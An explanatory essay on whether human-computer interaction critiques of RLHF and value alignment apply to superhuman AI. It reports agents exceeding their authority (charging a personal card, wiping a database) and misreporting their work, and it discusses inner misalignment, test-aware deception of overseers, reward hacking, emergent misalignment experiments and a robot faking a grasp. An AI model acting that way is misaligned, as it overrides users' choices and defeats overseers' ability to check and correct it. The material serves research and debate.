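# Whether human-computer interaction critiques of value alignment apply to superhuman AI systems

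## What the dispute is about

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with what people intend or value. This definition doesn't specify whether the system should follow a person's literal instruction, the intention behind it, the preferences revealed by their behavior, or their values. Researchers speak of value alignment when the target is human values rather than a single instruction. Human-computer interaction (HCI), part of the wider field of human-centered computing (HCC), studies how people use computer systems and how to design systems around them. In 2024, Gilbert claimed in *HCC Is All You Need* that the "sensible" kind of alignment is a branch of HCC, while the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that HCI had much to offer alignment, though not what machine learning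 researchers thought they needed.

The dispute is about where human preferences come from. HCI researchers say machine learning treats preferences as existing data to be collected, whereas people work out what they want while using a system. Many AI safety researchers accept this as a criticism of today's products but deny that it applies to the danger from far more capable systems.

Most of the criticism falls on one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model that can already write and show people, known as raters or annotators, pairs of its answers. Suppose the question was whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold. Answer A is two sentences long. Answer B runs to a page, with a list of warnings. The rater has a loose instruction to pick the more helpful answer, and clicks B. From many such clicks the developers fit a second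 model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred, and if B scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. In both methods, the training data include the rater's choice of B over A but not her reason for it. She may have valued the warnings, mistaken length for care, or chosen in a hurry.

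### The objections from HCI

People differ in what they value, and one person wants different things in different situations. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for presuming that it can define the relevant values apart from the setting in which people use a system. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far the field ignores this variation. Of the 94 papers on value alignment they read, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. The 82% figure is probably inflated, because Smart and colleagues selected papers that cite four landmark papers on training with human preferences. Their finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static is even less reliable, because annotators agreed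 on that question only 51% of the time. The figure for unnamed groups is more reliable, with agreement of about 80%, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's labelers and researchers.

A second complaint is that asking people for a preference partly creates it. Psychologists have known for decades that people will give an opinion they did not hold a minute earlier, and that the wording or order of questions can change it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this effect in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. One PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum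 harm score to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version of the same request. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, about 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. Three pairs is a small sample, and Ghafouri and colleagues allow that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better.

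The less consistent annotators also rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent ones, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators produces a better model. Because the inconsistency is skewed toward lower harm ratings, averaging over more raters of the same kind would not correct it. The wording of the question is also not the only influence on answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes how interface design can steer people toward answers that fit the developers' assumptions about choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that if people form preferences while using a system, the system helps produce the signals that its developers train it on.

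A rating can fail to capture even a settled preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual reasons: longer answers look more helpful, raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a halting correct one, and labels drift as the work goes on. Raters also interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, comforting, or something they can act on today. Asking a rater the same question again won't reveal this difference, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that such comparisons record preferences among outputs but don't measure whether a given user of the finished system finds that it reflects her goals or values.

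The fourth objection is that alignment continues after training, through use. It is the most far-reaching objection because better training data would not answer it. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) describe an agent (an AI system that plans and acts on a user's behalf) asked to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports that everything is set. The flight is suitable, but the agent has treated permission to book as permission to decide who pays. No rater could have settled in advance whether that was acceptable, and the user may have had no view about it until it happened. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) therefore look for alignment in the whole cycle of stating a goal, steering the work and checking the result.

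Several recent papers support this last view. Shen and Knearem (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that machine learning researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way, with machines adjusting to people but not people to machines. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, make much the same complaint about static records of preference. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, organized a workshop on dynamic, two-way alignment at CHI, the main HCI conference.

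### The reply from AI safety

Much AI safety research is about catastrophic risk, meaning very large and possibly irreversible harm, including people losing control over AI systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worried about machines much more intelligent than people. From this perspective, the objections above look like bugs. If an agent charges the wrong card, for example, its maker has a strong commercial reason to fix it.

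Safety researchers fear a system that understands exactly what people want and pursues something else. This is called inner misalignment, in which training was meant to reward one goal but the system ended up with another. In *alignment is not that hard*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote, "The issue is whether it cares." On this view, a superhuman AI would understand human morality better than humans do, so the danger doesn't come from misunderstanding, and developers could not remove it by improving how they ask people about their preferences. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains why a wrong goal could do so much harm. A very capable system would seek resources, power and its own preservation, which are useful for almost any goal, and it would choose the most efficient way to get them, whether or not that harmed people.

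Safety researchers can also aim for less than HCI researchers suppose. In a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote with disapproval, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that developers don't need to solve the hard philosophical questions about human values before they align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid the worst outcomes. If that is right, most of the HCI agenda is about improving systems that already avoid catastrophe.

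Some of the critics' own writing supports this division of labor. Terry and colleagues consider only users with a specific task and exclude AI safety and deceptive AI. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient that is critical of the talk of extinction, argues that alignment research mostly helps companies build products people will pay for. But the division is not clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field a technical agenda, named scalable oversight among its five problems. The term now covers methods that use AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone, so how well people judge matters to AI safety research too.

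### The answer from HCI

HCI researchers question that dependence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practices the work and follows what is going on. But the operator still has to step in on the rare occasions when the machine fails, which is when the work requires the most skill. Better machines fail less often and on harder cases, so their operators are worse prepared.

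Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can feed back into training. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes and train on them, the next system learns to produce plans that read smoothly, and the next overseer has even less reason to look closely. They also object that the view that alignment will make oversight unnecessary relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives a further reason for concern about ordinary failures, which is that even rare ones add up to a substantial risk across a very large number of uses.

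Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues collect is about people using current tools, who check less and lose skills. The claim that these problems worsen as systems become more capable rests more on Bainbridge's reasoning, and on a finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning also made them invent more tools and tool results. A direct test would give the same overseers a weaker and a stronger system and compare what they miss. The argument does address the safety researchers' reply about inner misalignment, which explains how a system might come to have a bad goal. Whether that goal leads to disaster depends partly on whether someone notices in time, and people have known weaknesses in noticing. Safety researchers can answer that a sufficiently capable deceiver would defeat even a rested and well-trained overseer, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

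### Superhuman systems, and what it means for a critique to apply

A system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at it, and generally superhuman if it does so at most intellectual tasks. Some systems are already superhuman at a single task. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts, who needed detailed analysis to see that it was excellent. For HCI, problems begin at a lower threshold, when a system outperforms the person using it. A coding assistant less skilled than expert programmers can still write programs that its user cannot check.

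The agents of 2026 are hard to place on a scale from below human to above it, because they work at superhuman speed but make elementary errors. As Mitchell and colleagues described them in August, they carry out long series of steps without a person directing each one, can exploit software flaws or move money, and produce intermediate actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review. They also call tools that do not exist and give misleading accounts of what they have done. In a 2025 case that Mitchell and colleagues cite, an agent wiped a production database. The agents' speed makes their errors harder to catch. Arguments about generally superhuman systems are still mostly about the future, but the HCI critics deny that they have to wait for such systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* likewise holds that the limits of alignment are visible without artificial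 general intelligence.

The claim that the HCI critique applies to superhuman systems may mean only that the failure persists. However capable the machine, people would still change their minds about a flight and make up an opinion when asked for one. But the failure need not persist, because developers increasingly let AI models do the rating, or train on tasks where a program can check the answer, which makes the defects of human ratings matter less. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as an open possibility, while noting that human preferences remain central to safety training.

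In a stronger sense, a critique applies if the failure it describes grows as systems improve. Mitchell and colleagues claim this about oversight. The example of the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 doesn't depend on this claim, because the problem there was asking the annotator for a judgment they did not have.

The third meaning is that fixing the failure would lower catastrophic risk. The safety reply is that it would not. The third meaning does not follow from the other two, because a problem can persist through every advance in AI and never be more than a nuisance. It does not depend on them either. Misread instructions may well become rarer as systems improve, but a single one could still do enormous damage if the system that misreads it is running a power grid.

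## The 2024 exchange over whether alignment is human-centered computing

Gilbert argues in only a few paragraphs that alignment belongs to HCC. He writes that in practice, work on alignment soon narrows to technical problems, such as learning a reward function that matches what users want or building models that can explain themselves. But the broader goal is to make a complex technology do what people want. HCC researchers have had that goal for over 40 years and have their own journals, conferences and US National Science Foundation funding program.

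Gilbert lists the questions they have worked on in that time: who the people are, how researchers can find out what they want, how stable those wants are, whether the people can help with the design, and whether the result is good for them. HCI researchers raise most of the same questions about RLHF. Gilbert would like alignment researchers to draw on the existing work instead of reinventing it under new names, and suggests they may not need the word "alignment" at all.

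Gilbert limits his claim to "sensible" alignment. He writes that the word "alignment" became popular among "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", and he cites work linking it with eugenics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.) He sets that usage aside and addresses the one now common in universities and companies, so he offers no argument about superhuman systems.

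He also restates his argument as an equation, "in an effort to observe norms". It is a joke about machine learning papers, but it is worth reading literally:

{(AI, L) : L ∈ 𝓛, AI ∈ argmin_AI′ ∫_H L(AI′, h) dh} ⊂ HCC

Here H is the space of what people want, and a loss function L measures how badly a system AI′ serves a particular want h. The integral adds up the losses, and argmin picks out the systems with the lowest total. The left side is therefore the set of all pairs of a loss function and a system that minimizes the total loss under it, and Gilbert places the whole set inside HCC.

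The equation does not limit how capable the system may be, so a superhuman system that minimized the total would belong to the set too. But the equation only describes the system developers want and does not include a method for recognizing one. Developers cannot calculate the loss for everything a system will ever do. They estimate it from observed behavior, and two systems with the same estimate may behave differently later. Even if alignment is part of HCC by definition, HCC researchers may have no way to tell those two systems apart.

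### Hullman's answer and the hidden goal

Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, thought the HCI researchers had a point but doubted they would be much help with the problems machine learning researchers had already chosen. RLHF raises many questions about people, such as how to present the choice between two answers and how much a developer can reasonably learn from one rater. Hullman suspected that the most relevant work on these questions came from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive and judge stimuli, or from decision science, and thought machine learning researchers could probably work out the rest themselves.

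Hullman compared HCI to a consulting statistician. A client has a big, messy dataset and wants a technique that will show how to improve some outcome. The statistician may help most by telling the client that no technique will work and that they need to collect different data. HCI researchers could do something similar for alignment, because they try to understand what people need before deciding what to build, and they expect different groups to need different things. Hullman thought that taking this seriously would mean rethinking nearly everything about the models that people use directly.

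A commenter suggested collecting cases in which an HCI perspective had forced a team to throw away a lot of work. Hullman offered the example of a display for health experts working with outbreak data. The designers had expected to show statistical uncertainty, but the larger uncertainty came from differences in data quality between places, which the experts tracked only in their heads. She admitted that this was not really a failed system, since the designers had consulted the experts from the start and learned of the problem early. She also pointed to a paper arguing that some projects that predict individual behavior to decide on criminal release, hiring or welfare referrals were bad ideas to begin with, and that a better interface could not fix them.

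Hullman argued that HCI researchers have to do the persuading, because the average machine learning researcher has little incentive to adopt a slower and messier way of working while the field moves so fast. In her view, HCI researchers who want alignment done differently should learn enough machine learning to make concrete suggestions.

Commenters returned to the kind of alignment that Gilbert had set aside. One defined alignment as the difference between an AI that can duplicate a strawberry at the cellular level and one that can do so without destroying the world as a side effect. Another predicted that a typical alignment researcher would call the user interface one of many places where an advanced system could fail critically, and would worry more about the others. This commenter asked readers to imagine a powerful AI system that nobody quite understands, which contains a component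 with a goal incompatible with human goals and is smart enough to manipulate people to achieve it. The commenter could not see how better interface design would address this and thought it was mostly a technical machine learning problem, though interface work might still be valuable.

Hullman replied that many people in HCI would be offended by the idea that their field was just about the final interface layer, because they think users' values and needs should inform every possible step of design and development. She did not claim that this would deal with the hidden goal, and she conceded that HCI would not solve many of the specific problems that machine learning researchers call alignment. But her reply implies that HCI has a role at the stage when a hidden goal would form, since researchers who help choose the training data and tasks have some influence over what the system learns. It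 is still unclear whether their expertise would help them stop it from learning a bad goal.

Hullman was also doubtful about getting users to check a model's predictions, a problem much closer to HCI's usual work. Another commenter described product teams that tell users to verify predictions, and users who ignore the advice soon after they start using the product. Hullman thought it would be hard in general to design a system that gets users to check if they have no incentive to. She had just seen some tools that display several versions of a model's answer, but comparing versions does little good if they all contain the same misinformation.

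### How a wrong goal can survive correct training

Inner misalignment can arise even when everyone is clear about what they want. Suppose developers train an agent in a virtual building and reward it each time it follows an instruction, such as fetching a key from the third floor. The building is full of traps, and an agent that falls into one can no longer move, so it usually fails its task and gets no reward. Training therefore favors agents that avoid traps.

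Two different agents could do equally well here. One avoids traps only because it cannot fetch a key from the bottom of a pit. The other also follows instructions, but it has acquired staying out of traps as a goal of its own, which it would put ahead of an instruction if the two ever conflicted. In this building they never do. Write π₁ and π₂ for the two agents' policies, meaning the rules by which they choose an action in each situation s, and R for the total reward:

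If π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every s in training, then R(π₁) = R(π₂).

Training on this reward therefore doesn't favor the first agent over the second. Which one emerges depends on other things, such as which policy the learning method finds more easily. The difference shows only when someone tells the agent to walk into a trap or to let itself be switched off, because only the first agent obeys.

A perfect interface and a perfect rater would not change this. Developers could express every instruction exactly as they meant it, and the agents could interpret it correctly. The person scoring the results could see everything that happened, have settled preferences and never make a mistake. That would remove every fault in human ratings that HCI researchers complain about, but both agents would still fetch the key and deserve full marks, so the scores would not distinguish them. A clearer display of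 what the agents did wouldn't help either, because they did the same things. Developers would need to see how each agent arrives at its actions, and they cannot design a display of that until machine learning researchers have found out how to extract it.

The developers can also change the training. If they sometimes order the agent into a trap and reward it for going, the second agent starts to lose reward. This works for any conflict that somebody has thought of, but a general-purpose system would meet more incentives in training than its developers could foresee. HCI researchers could help, since part of their job is to find out about the odd situations in which people use a product. Users could also help by reporting what went wrong.

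This assumes that the second agent reveals itself when tested. If it were capable enough to recognize a test, it could walk into the trap, keep its goal, and refuse on a later occasion that mattered more. The trap example requires only a fairly simple agent. The commenter's version applies specifically to very capable systems, because the agent must be able to manage the people watching it.

### Experiments on what models learn from bad examples

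In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues built what amounts to a small version of the trap problem. They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions in which the user proposes an answer. In every example the user's answer is correct, and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and then works through the problem. A model that checked the answer would fit these examples, and so would one that agreed with everybody. The training made Gemma sycophantic, and it confirmed wrong answers too.

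Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy by asking for it during training. They added a sentence to each training prompt telling the model that the user was correct, and left that sentence out when they tested the model. Most sentences of this kind made the model less sycophantic.

The same method worked on reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the intended task. Wichers and colleagues trained the model Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts explicitly requested such programs, the trained model hacked less and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four requests they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think the model probably learned to follow instructions and write proper code from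 these examples without picking up the habit of cheating.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and later work found that examples of reward hacking can also cause it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, also from 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets, though the models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. One of the datasets contained only strange tastes in art and music.

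The added line has to describe the problem. Tan and colleagues got a good result when they told the model that its code often had a subtle error, but not when they used a placebo of similar length and style that said only that users often ask for code. They suspect that training changes a model more when the examples are more surprising. Insecure code is surprising from a helpful assistant, and training can make it less surprising by making the model a worse assistant in general. If the prompt already described the assistant as evil, training would change the model less. To check this, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented associations worked only after the model had learned them.

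Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy answers it is given. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method with reinforcement learning in the company's production training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that presenting the hacks as acceptable in the prompt substantially reduced emergent misalignment there too. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model remained misaligned in some contexts when they relied on later RLHF training to correct it.

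These results partly support the HCI side. In the supervised experiments, the added sentence changed the description of the task but not the training answers, and this affected how the model behaved in unrelated conversations. HCI researchers have long complained that developers record what people choose but discard the reasons and the setting. Here the setting had a large effect on a failure similar to the one the commenter had called mostly technical.

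But the added sentence asks the model for something the developers don't want, and experience of writing for human readers would be a poor guide to wording it. In the arithmetic experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate sentences on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behavior. In four of the five cases they examined, the amount of bad behavior a sentence brought out predicted how well it would work, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Because this method is an experiment on a machine, safety researchers can fairly claim it as their kind of work.

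The method is also less reliable than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for legitimate purposes such as teaching. Almost none of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the same questions appeared inside a note about preparing materials for a class. One misaligned answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note. In models trained with the "malicious, evil assistant" line, even a harmless instruction such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the misalignment back.

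Diluting the bad data didn't remove the problem either. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training data and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to no more than about 2% of standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 31.2%. The older GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time on that test and 0.3% on the class-materials test. The newer model did worse on both tests, but two models are not enough to show that the problem grows with capability.

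Anthropic's training may leave less of this behind, because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then trained it on those answers. The exact prompt from training still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Prompts that only resembled the training prompt produced none.

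An HCI researcher who watched people ask one of these models everyday questions would have seen almost nothing wrong, as the hidden-goal argument predicts. But the models are still far from the system the commenter described. They answer badly when a prompt resembles their training data, and the experiments don't show that they have a goal of their own or conceal anything on purpose. Someone who knows the training data can guess many of the triggers, and HCI researchers are well placed to find out how people will use the model and therefore which triggers are likely to occur in practice. Knowing both would not be enough to guard against a system that chose when to misbehave.

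### Disagreement within HCI about AGI

Gilbert left AGI out, but Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, thinks HCI should prepare for it. *HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025) sets out a research program that includes interaction techniques, physical devices, and methods for evaluating AI systems and collecting data. Morris was still presenting the program in January 2026, in a lecture at the University of Washington.

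Morris raises the questions most relevant to the commenter's objection in the abstract of another talk, *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, where she describes going from skepticism about AGI to believing it is less than a decade away. She asks how to create interfaces for systems that may deceive their users, intentionally or not, and how to bridge the "gulf of evaluation", HCI's name for the difficulty of telling whether a system has done what one wanted. This is harder if the system reaches its answer by methods unlike human thinking or too complex for the user to understand. Terry and colleagues set deceptive AI aside, but Morris wants HCI to address it, and she warns that the field must not become a "second class citizen" to AI.

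She poses these as research questions and does not answer them. Much of what an interface to a deceptive system displays comes from the system itself, so to catch a false report, the user needs information from somewhere else, such as an action log that the system cannot alter.

Ben Shneiderman, who helped to found HCI, proposed in his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI* that every robot have the equivalent of a flight data recorder, so that people could study failures and near misses. This would help with repeated, survivable failures, but would be much less useful if the first serious failure was irreversible.

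Shneiderman's main proposal was to keep people in control. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that knew the user's interests and could therefore take the initiative. He wanted software that users understood and directed themselves. He held the same view in 2021, when he predicted that future technologies would be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than teammates. One of his examples is dragging a file to the trash, where the user chooses the action and sees it happen. He blamed the preference for machine autonomy for deaths in self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, among other failures.

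He also urged readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines could exceed or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol five years earlier, so he presumably did not mean that machines could never outperform people at specific tasks. Morris thinks that AI may soon match or exceed typical human abilities across many cognitive tasks, and she wants HCI to plan for that.

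If developers followed Shneiderman's advice, a system with a hidden goal would have fewer opportunities to do harm, because it would act only when told to and its user would see each step. However, the agents that companies already sell do not work this way. Keeping a system as a tool also does not guarantee that it has learned the right thing. For example, GPT-4.1 only answered questions in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Developers could also aim for a delegate, a system between a tool and an autonomous agent that acts on its own within a task but has no goals outside it. They would then have to find out whether training had produced a real delegate or a system that behaved like one only in the situations they had tested.

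## Specifying, steering and checking a system that knows more than its user

A person who wants to delete a file on a computer has to work out how to do it, and then whether the file is gone. The design researcher Don Norman called the difficulty of finding the right action the gulf of execution, and the difficulty of telling what the system has done the gulf of evaluation. Good design narrows both. For example, people can guess that they should drag the file to a picture of a trash can, and they then see it vanish from its folder.

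In conventional software, users choose from operations that somebody designed, such as deleting a file. With a chatbot or a coding assistant, they describe the outcome they want and leave the system to find the operations. Terry and colleagues revised Norman's account to cover this kind of interaction. They describe three gulfs instead of two, bridged by specification alignment (agreement on the task), process alignment (agreement on the method) and evaluation alignment (help with checking).

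### What the user and the system have to agree on

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to write a to-do app without mentioning a programming language, a device or any features. The assistant can reply that it will use JavaScript and HTML and let people add and delete items, which gives her a chance to object. Specification alignment can also mean correcting the user. If she asks for a programming language the model never learned, the assistant should say so.

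Terry and colleagues don't expect people to settle everything in advance. If a wrong guess would do little harm, the assistant can write something and let the user correct it. If an action is expensive, dangerous or irreversible, the user should be able to confirm the plan first. By this rule, the agent that charged a personal card for a flight should have asked before paying.

For process alignment, the assistant could say which libraries and coding style it will use. A more ambitious example is a research tool that turns a request in ordinary English into spreadsheet code. The tool hides the code and shows the user a description of its steps, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process. If she edits the description, the tool writes new code from her version. People who tried the tool found the descriptions useful for understanding the code and fixing errors. Because a fixed procedure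 derived the descriptions from the code, they were also trustworthy in a way that an agent's own account of its work is not guaranteed to be.

Evaluation alignment covers both verifying a result and understanding it. The user can verify the to-do app by running it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. She may need comments or a diagram to understand the code, and a novice will need more help than an expert. Terry and colleagues consider understanding much harder to achieve than verification, but worth aiming for when a system matches or exceeds its users. Even experts can fail to verify a result. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years checking a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify that it was correct.

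Norman expected good design to be able to bridge the gulfs he described, but Terry and colleagues concede that, for a sufficiently advanced system, it may be impossible to bridge theirs completely. Such a system could have so many uses, some of them unknown to its makers, that it could not list them all for a user. Even machine learning experts cannot yet determine a neural network's method from its inner workings. For many tasks, the user may also be unable to check the result. Although this is a prediction rather than a measured result, some HCI researchers therefore expect the problem to grow with capability and do not expect interface design alone to solve it. Early language models, for example, were poor at following instructions, and one of the more effective remedies was further training.

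### Tools, autonomous systems and delegates

Shneiderman's remedy was to keep AI systems as tools. A general system fits that model poorly because a tool has preset controls, each for a particular function, and no set of controls could cover everything a general system can do. People deal with this problem among themselves by talking, so language is the likely interface. Long tasks also require decisions nobody foresaw. Someone who asks a system to run a company can't specify each decision in advance, and may know very little about what the system is doing at any given time.

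The opposite extreme is a system that acquires goals in training and pursues them indefinitely, with nobody able to veto its actions. Developers might build one anyway, because a system that doesn't wait for people is faster. Trading firms already let algorithms buy and sell without human approval, though they can take only a narrow range of actions.

A supervised delegate, which acts on its own only within the task its user gave it, would lie between the two. This is a more modest target than a system built to serve a person's deepest values, which might conclude that it understood those values better than she did and then hide information from her or ignore her instructions. A delegate would defer to her when she told it not to act. But it also wouldn't do her useful favors outside the task or stop her from making a series of bad choices. Safety researchers who favor delegates accept these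 drawbacks because a clear limit is easier to train and prevents a gradual slide toward full autonomy.

Developers usually train a system and then release it. Under this proposal, training would continue after release, with users providing the supervision. They would report misunderstandings, omissions and actions that nobody requested, and developers would train later versions on these reports. Users would mark down even a welcome action if it went beyond the task. They can judge whether an agent stayed within its task more easily than whether its actions will turn out well in the long run. The reports would also come from real use, which a hired rater comparing two answers never sees. Although the proposal comes from AI safety, it would answer several HCI objections to RLHF.

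But users who are delighted with a result have little reason to report that the agent exceeded its task, and they can only report what they notice. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A more capable system could find ways of looking good that are much harder to spot. Users would then need other AI systems to help them supervise, and those systems would need supervision too.

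### Whether interface design and alignment are the same problem

One participant in an AI safety forum discussion defined alignment as translating what a human wants into a format a machine can use. In the same terms, interface design means helping the human do the translating. On this view, the two are roughly the same problem, and keeping AI as a tool only shifts that work from the machine to the person.

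This participant, the more skeptical of the two, took from Norman the idea that interfaces to complicated systems are confusing by default. A rough translation of what the user wants is good enough for an ordinary system, because a misunderstanding won't kill anybody, but not for an extremely capable one, partly because it could create situations unlike any that people know. For example, "Keep the office cool" is clear enough when the choice is between a fan and an air conditioner, but much less clear when the machine could rebuild the office or alter the climate.

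The other participant, who was more optimistic, asked why the interface had to be confusing and whether people could just talk to such a system and expect it to know what they meant. The skeptic replied that a system could in principle predict the world in terms of molecules, without any concept of a person who means things. The skeptic was more concerned that even if a system had a concept of what people want, its developers would still have to make it act on that concept. The optimist agreed that this was the central problem. It is close to the problem of inner misalignment.

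They differed on how good the solution has to be. The optimist expected that training a system to follow instructions would give it an imperfect version of the right goal, but one good enough for it to do useful work, accept correction and not try to kill anyone. At first, the methods would only have to work on systems about as intelligent as people. Researchers could then improve the methods as the systems improved, with the systems' help. The skeptic answered that such training rewards a stand-in for helpfulness and may produce a system that tries to look helpful. Without better theory, developers would have no direct way to tell whether they had such a system, even in hindsight. Both thought that much depended on how suddenly capabilities increase, and the optimist conceded that most of these arguments would fail if the increase was explosive.

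Researchers could test some of this by giving successive models the same vague requests, having each model restate the task before starting, and asking users whether the restatement was right. If later models made fewer mistakes, even on unfamiliar tasks, that would support the optimist's claim that capable systems know what people mean. It would not show that they act on that knowledge, since a system that aimed only for approval would also restate the task correctly. The skeptic wanted to inspect a system's internal data structures to see whether it had a concept of human values and whether that concept drove its behavior. That would require tools that can reliably identify such a concept inside a neural network.

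The optimist's belief that methods can keep pace also implies that a safeguard developed on one model should still catch most of the next model's errors. Researchers could test this by applying each safeguard unchanged to the following model and recording how many errors it missed. If safeguards lost effectiveness slowly enough for people to replace them in time, the optimist would be right. A safeguard that worked well on one model and failed almost completely on the next would support the skeptic's view. The comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by Dubiński and colleagues is a small example of the data required.

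### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, grouped into 372 families. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science. If even a fraction of the claims are correct, the model can do mathematics that most readers of the manuscripts can't.

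Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a model with a hidden goal could not get a false step past a sound kernel by being persuasive. However, the kernel can have faults, and proofs by AI systems may exploit them.

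Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a more extreme case from November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it with a short explanatory note as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long. Reading one line per second without stopping would take more than six months. If Lean's kernel accepts the code, and the code proves a correct formal statement of the hypothesis, nobody has to read the rest to know that the hypothesis is true.

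### Stating the theorem

Somebody does have to make sure that it is the right statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem from first-year analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The interval from 0 to 1, including both ends, is a compact set. The theorem says that a continuous function f on a compact set K has a highest point x:

There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

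A translator could easily swap the order:

For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The second version is true of any function, because x can be the same point as y. Lean would accept a very short, valid proof of it, but that proof would establish nothing about maximums. Another plausible version is false because it leaves out the condition that K contains at least one point.

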